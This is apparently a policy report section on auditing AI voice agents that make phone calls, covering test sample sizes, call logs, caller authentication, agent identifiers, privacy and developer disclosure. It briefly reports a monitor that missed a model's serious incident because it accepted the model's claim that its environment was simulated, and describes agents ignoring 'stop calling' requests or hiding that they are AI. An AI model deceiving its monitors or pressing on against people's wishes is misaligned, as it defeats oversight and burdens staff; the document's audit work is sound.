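Suppose an agent makes 300 simulated calls and breaks no rule. If its true violation rate is *p*, and the calls are independent, the chance of this happening is

(1 − *p*)^300.

An agent that breaks the rules in 1% of calls has a 0.99^300, or about 5%, chance of passing a 300-call test without a violation. If an agent passes, the auditor can therefore rule out rates of 1% or more by the usual statistical standard, but not a rate just below 1%. At that rate, the agent would break the rules in almost 10,000 of a million real calls. An agent with a rate of 0.1% would pass the test about three times in four.

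As a rule of thumb, if an auditor checks *n* calls and finds no bad ones, the true rate of bad calls could still be as high as about 3/*n*. To show that an agent makes no more than 100 bad calls in a million, the auditor therefore needs about 30,000 calls with no bad ones among them. This is affordable in a simulation. At the $0.05 a minute that xAI charges for its voice agents, 30,000 six-minute calls would cost $9,000, plus the cost of the simulated employee.

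But the calculation holds only if the simulated calls resemble the agent's real ones. An auditor who simulates 30,000 haircut bookings learns little about how the agent behaves when a company refuses a refund and the agent's user has told it to keep trying. The auditor would do better to focus on difficult cases like this one. If the agent breaks a rule in 2% of them, and they make up 5% of its real calls, they alone account for 1,000 rule-breaking calls per million. The auditor has to get the 5% figure from a source other than the simulation.

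### Developers' call logs

The developer's logs can supply that figure because they cover the calls that agents actually made. Phone numbers and times are enough to find repeat and parallel calls without reading the conversations. Timed transcripts show when the agent disclosed that it was an AI and whether an employee asked it to stop. The log of the agent's earlier steps shows whether it opened the company's website before dialling.

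No person can read a million transcripts, but software can narrow them down. To investigate its security incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This simple scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. For phone calls, the scan could flag phrases like "stop calling" and any second call to the same number within a day. People should also read a random sample of the calls the software didn't flag, to find out what it misses. If 3,000 of these contain no violation, the rule of thumb above puts the missed ones at no more than about 1,000 per million.

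The same investigation shows that a log review can miss incidents if the logs are incomplete. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that it should have included. It found the missing set, which contained a fourth incident, while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation it had asked to investigate. Auditors of phone agents should therefore check that they have every call, perhaps by comparing the logs with the developer's phone bills.

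The other problem was with software that checked the models' written reasoning for dangerous behaviour. When Anthropic tested this software on the incidents, it missed the most serious one because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. A phone agent might likewise reason that a mechanic's "don't call again" applied only to that day. The auditor should judge the call by what the mechanic said and what the agent did next.

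Anthropic's agreement with METR gives METR access to transcripts and lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended. A developer of phone agents could sign a similar agreement, though under a voluntary agreement the developer chooses the auditor and negotiates what the auditor may see.

Call logs contain details of users' debts and illnesses, and the words of employees who never agreed to take part in an audit. To protect their privacy, an auditor could do most of the work on the developer's own systems and take away only counts, not the logs themselves.

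### Records kept by the services called

A call centre's phone system typically records when a call arrives, how long an employee talks and whether she transfers it. These records are the best source for measuring how much staff time each task takes, especially if the centre also logs the work an employee does after hanging up. They cover calls from every developer's agents, and the centre can compare these with calls from people about the same problem in the same week. A hair salon has only the call list on its phone, so an audit of small businesses would need volunteers to keep a tally.

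Outsiders would have difficulty knowing which callers were AI agents. Employees could press a key to mark them, but they would miss agents that sound human and don't disclose what they are. They might also mistake some people with unusual speech for agents. The phone number doesn't help much either, since Grok can call from its user's own number.

Matching the two sets of records would reveal how many agents staff miss. Suppose a developer confirms that its agents called a support desk 1,000 times in a month, and staff marked 600 of those calls. They recognised 60%. If they marked 1,500 calls in total, the desk probably received about

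1,500 ÷ 0.6 = 2,500

calls from AI agents. This assumes that staff rarely mark people by mistake and that they recognise other developers' agents equally well. The second assumption is doubtful, because a developer that cooperates with an audit probably also makes its agents disclose what they are. The true number could then be higher.

Services also have their own interests. A company that wants to ban agents to pay fewer refunds has a reason to blame them for its long queues. Comparing its records with the developer's would make it harder for either to exaggerate.

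### Why auditors should not test on real staff

The most realistic test would be to have agents phone real support desks unannounced, as mystery shoppers do, but every call would take up staff time the audit is meant to protect. Ruling out a rate above 100 bad calls per million would require 30,000 calls. At six minutes each, they would take 3,000 staff hours, or nearly a year and a half of one employee's paid time. At a desk near capacity, the calls would also lengthen the wait for everyone else. Testing whether an agent obeys a request to stop calling is worse, because a failed test means another call to someone who has asked to be left alone.

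An auditor can test agents without adding calls to a real service by hiring experienced call-centre workers to staff an imitation desk for a week. This also gives her a realistic measure of how many staff minutes the agents use. With a company's permission, she could instead study the calls it already gets from customers' agents. On crisis lines, even studying existing calls needs great care, because the records concern people in distress.

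### Tracing a call to its agent

A mechanic who wants to complain about an agent usually has only the number on his screen. Caller authentication, technical proof of which number or organisation a call comes from, can tell him whether that number is genuine. The US system is known as STIR/SHAKEN. The phone company that puts a call onto an internet-based network attaches a digital signature and one of three grades, which the FCC's *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) explains:

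- **A:** the company knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number.
- **B:** the company knows its customer but has not verified the link to the number.
- **C:** the company is passing on a call that began elsewhere, such as abroad, and has no relationship with the caller.

The recipient's phone company checks the signature and may show a tick on the recipient's screen. None of the grades shows whether a person or a machine is speaking. If Grok calls from its user's own number, the call can properly get an A, as it would if she had made the call herself. The customer whose call is graded may also be a reseller of phone service, and the phone company that assigns the grade may then know nothing about the person or software using the line.

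The system has gaps even as proof of the number. It works only on internet-based networks, and the signature can disappear when a call crosses older equipment. ATIS, an industry standards body, has published a way to send the signature separately. A high grade can also be wrong. TNS, which sells call security to phone companies, reported in 2026 that 17% of calls confirmed to be from faked numbers had an A grade.

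#### Verified names

In October 2025, the FCC proposed requiring phone companies to send a verified caller name whenever they tell a recipient that a number is unlikely to be fake. The caller's phone company would have to take reasonable steps to check the name. The package would also mark calls from abroad, according to Kelley Drye's *Look Who’s Calling*. The comment period ended in February 2026, according to Readymode's *New FCC Compliance Changes To Keep An Eye On in 2026* (2026). In May 2026, the FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) still described the name requirement as a proposal.

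Verified names would help most when the developer places calls under its own name. A garage could see "Google" before picking up. But if Grok called from its user's number, the screen would presumably show the user's name, and the employee would expect to hear that person. Rich Call Data, the technical standard behind the proposal, can also carry the reason for a call. If a developer entered "AI agent, billing dispute", the phone system of the company receiving the call could count such calls automatically. This would take little effort, but the developer would have to choose to do it.

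The FCC also oversees an industry process for tracing suspected illegal calls from one phone company to the next until the source is found. That process would not cover an agent that lawfully phones a salon four times in a week. In its May 2026 document on caller authentication, the FCC set aside its rules on artificial voices as "not relevant to the discussion here", so the salon cannot currently use the authentication and artificial-voice rules together to find out which agent called.

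#### An identifier for the agent itself

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session with one user. The identifier would come with information such as a description of the system, its past incidents and any other agents it had started.

In one example, a user's agent starts several other agents, some of them on other companies' systems, to make scam calls. Each agent passes its identifier to the telephone service, which stores it with the record of the call. When victims complain, investigators look up the identifiers and trace them back to the original agent and its user. The same records would help with less serious problems. If a mechanic reported the time of an unwanted call, the telephone service could find the agent's identifier and pass it to the developer, which could stop that agent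 and examine similar ones.

Chan and colleagues note that police could often trace scam calls through internet addresses anyway, so identifiers might only save time. The scheme also has to prevent cheating by altering an identifier in transit, inventing one, or attaching a genuine one to a different agent. People who run their own agents could avoid the scheme unless telephone services required an identifier. The researchers recommend limited trials, especially where AI systems contact people or move money, and would let agents without identifiers keep using services, perhaps at a reduced rate.

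Phone networks have no standard field for such an identifier. Serafini (2026), in *Request for comments on draft-nser-sip-ai-problem-statement-00*, asked internet engineers to consider one for AI voice systems, because existing call identifiers can be lost when a call is transferred or passes between networks. His draft is an early description of the problem by an individual, and it is more about matching records than telling the recipient who is calling.

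#### The cost to users' privacy

An identifier that lets a mechanic complain about an agent could also let companies track the agent's user. If the agent gave the same identifier to a clinic, a debt adviser and an insurer, they could combine their records on the user, much as advertisers use cookies to follow people across websites. Chan and colleagues warn that the times and details of an agent's actions may identify its user even if the identifier contains no name. Hackers or an overreaching government could obtain the developer's list of which identifier belongs to whom, and companies might unfairly refuse some users because their records resemble other people's. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that thieves could steal identifiers and that attackers could use them to target particular people.

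A developer could reduce the tracking by giving the agent a different random identifier for each organisation it calls. The garage could still report a bad call, but it could not use the identifier to match its records with the insurer's. An auditor who needs only totals would not need to know who the users are. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that summary statistics based on identifiers could show governments and the public how much agents operate in high-risk settings. The safest record of calls to crisis lines is probably a simple count.

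### What developers disclose today

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of what developers publish. It records 45 kinds of information about each of 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, based on public sources and corrections from the developers.

| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
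| No published results of internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
| Publishes stable technical details that let websites recognise it | 7 |
| Signs its requests to websites cryptographically | 1 |

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, so a website can verify that a visit came from it. Six other agents appear to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. According to the AI Agent Index website, developers disclose safety tests of the agent itself, as distinct from the model inside it, for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents.

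These figures come from documents. Staufer and colleagues did not test any of the agents, so one with no documented practice may still disclose that it is an AI. The Index covers how agents behave on websites but not on phone calls. It also leaves out agents built for a single field, which would exclude those that only phone health insurers, and predates Grok Bot's calling feature by ten months. But it gives a fair idea of how much outsiders can expect to learn by asking developers. The researchers gave every developer four weeks to correct its entry, and only four of the 30 provided substantive comments.

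Staufer and colleagues also found that several companies often share control of one agent, which makes an audit harder. For example, if Grok Bot places a phone call through Bland, one company has the user's instructions, another may have the audio, and a phone company has the number and the length of the call. An auditor with only one company's records could not work out how many minutes of staff time each task took.

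### Who could require an audit?

Neither the US Telephone Consumer Protection Act nor Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish how many calls their agents place or to open their logs to outsiders. European authorities can investigate an agent that fails to disclose that it is an AI, but Article 50 doesn't limit repeat calls or the staff time agents use. Staufer and colleagues conclude from the gaps they found that voluntary reporting is not enough and that governments may need to set requirements.

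Telephone companies could act sooner, because an agent cannot call a restaurant without a line. They could provide lines only to developers who keep call logs and let an auditor inspect them. In April 2026, the FCC asked for comments on proposed rules that would require phone companies to verify and keep information about their customers. Such rules would make it easier to find the developer behind a number, but not to learn what its agents do. Phone companies earn money from calls, so they have little reason to be strict unless regulators or other customers pressure them.

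Large organisations that receive many calls also have bargaining power. A health insurer could accept AI callers only from vendors that share their records. A public office could offer agents a dedicated channel on the same terms. The organisation and the vendor would first have to agree on what counts as a repeat call or a completed task, and on a code that marks AI callers in the phone system.

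A salon or a garage has no such leverage, so its owner would learn how a developer's agents treat other businesses only if a regulator required the developer to publish that information.
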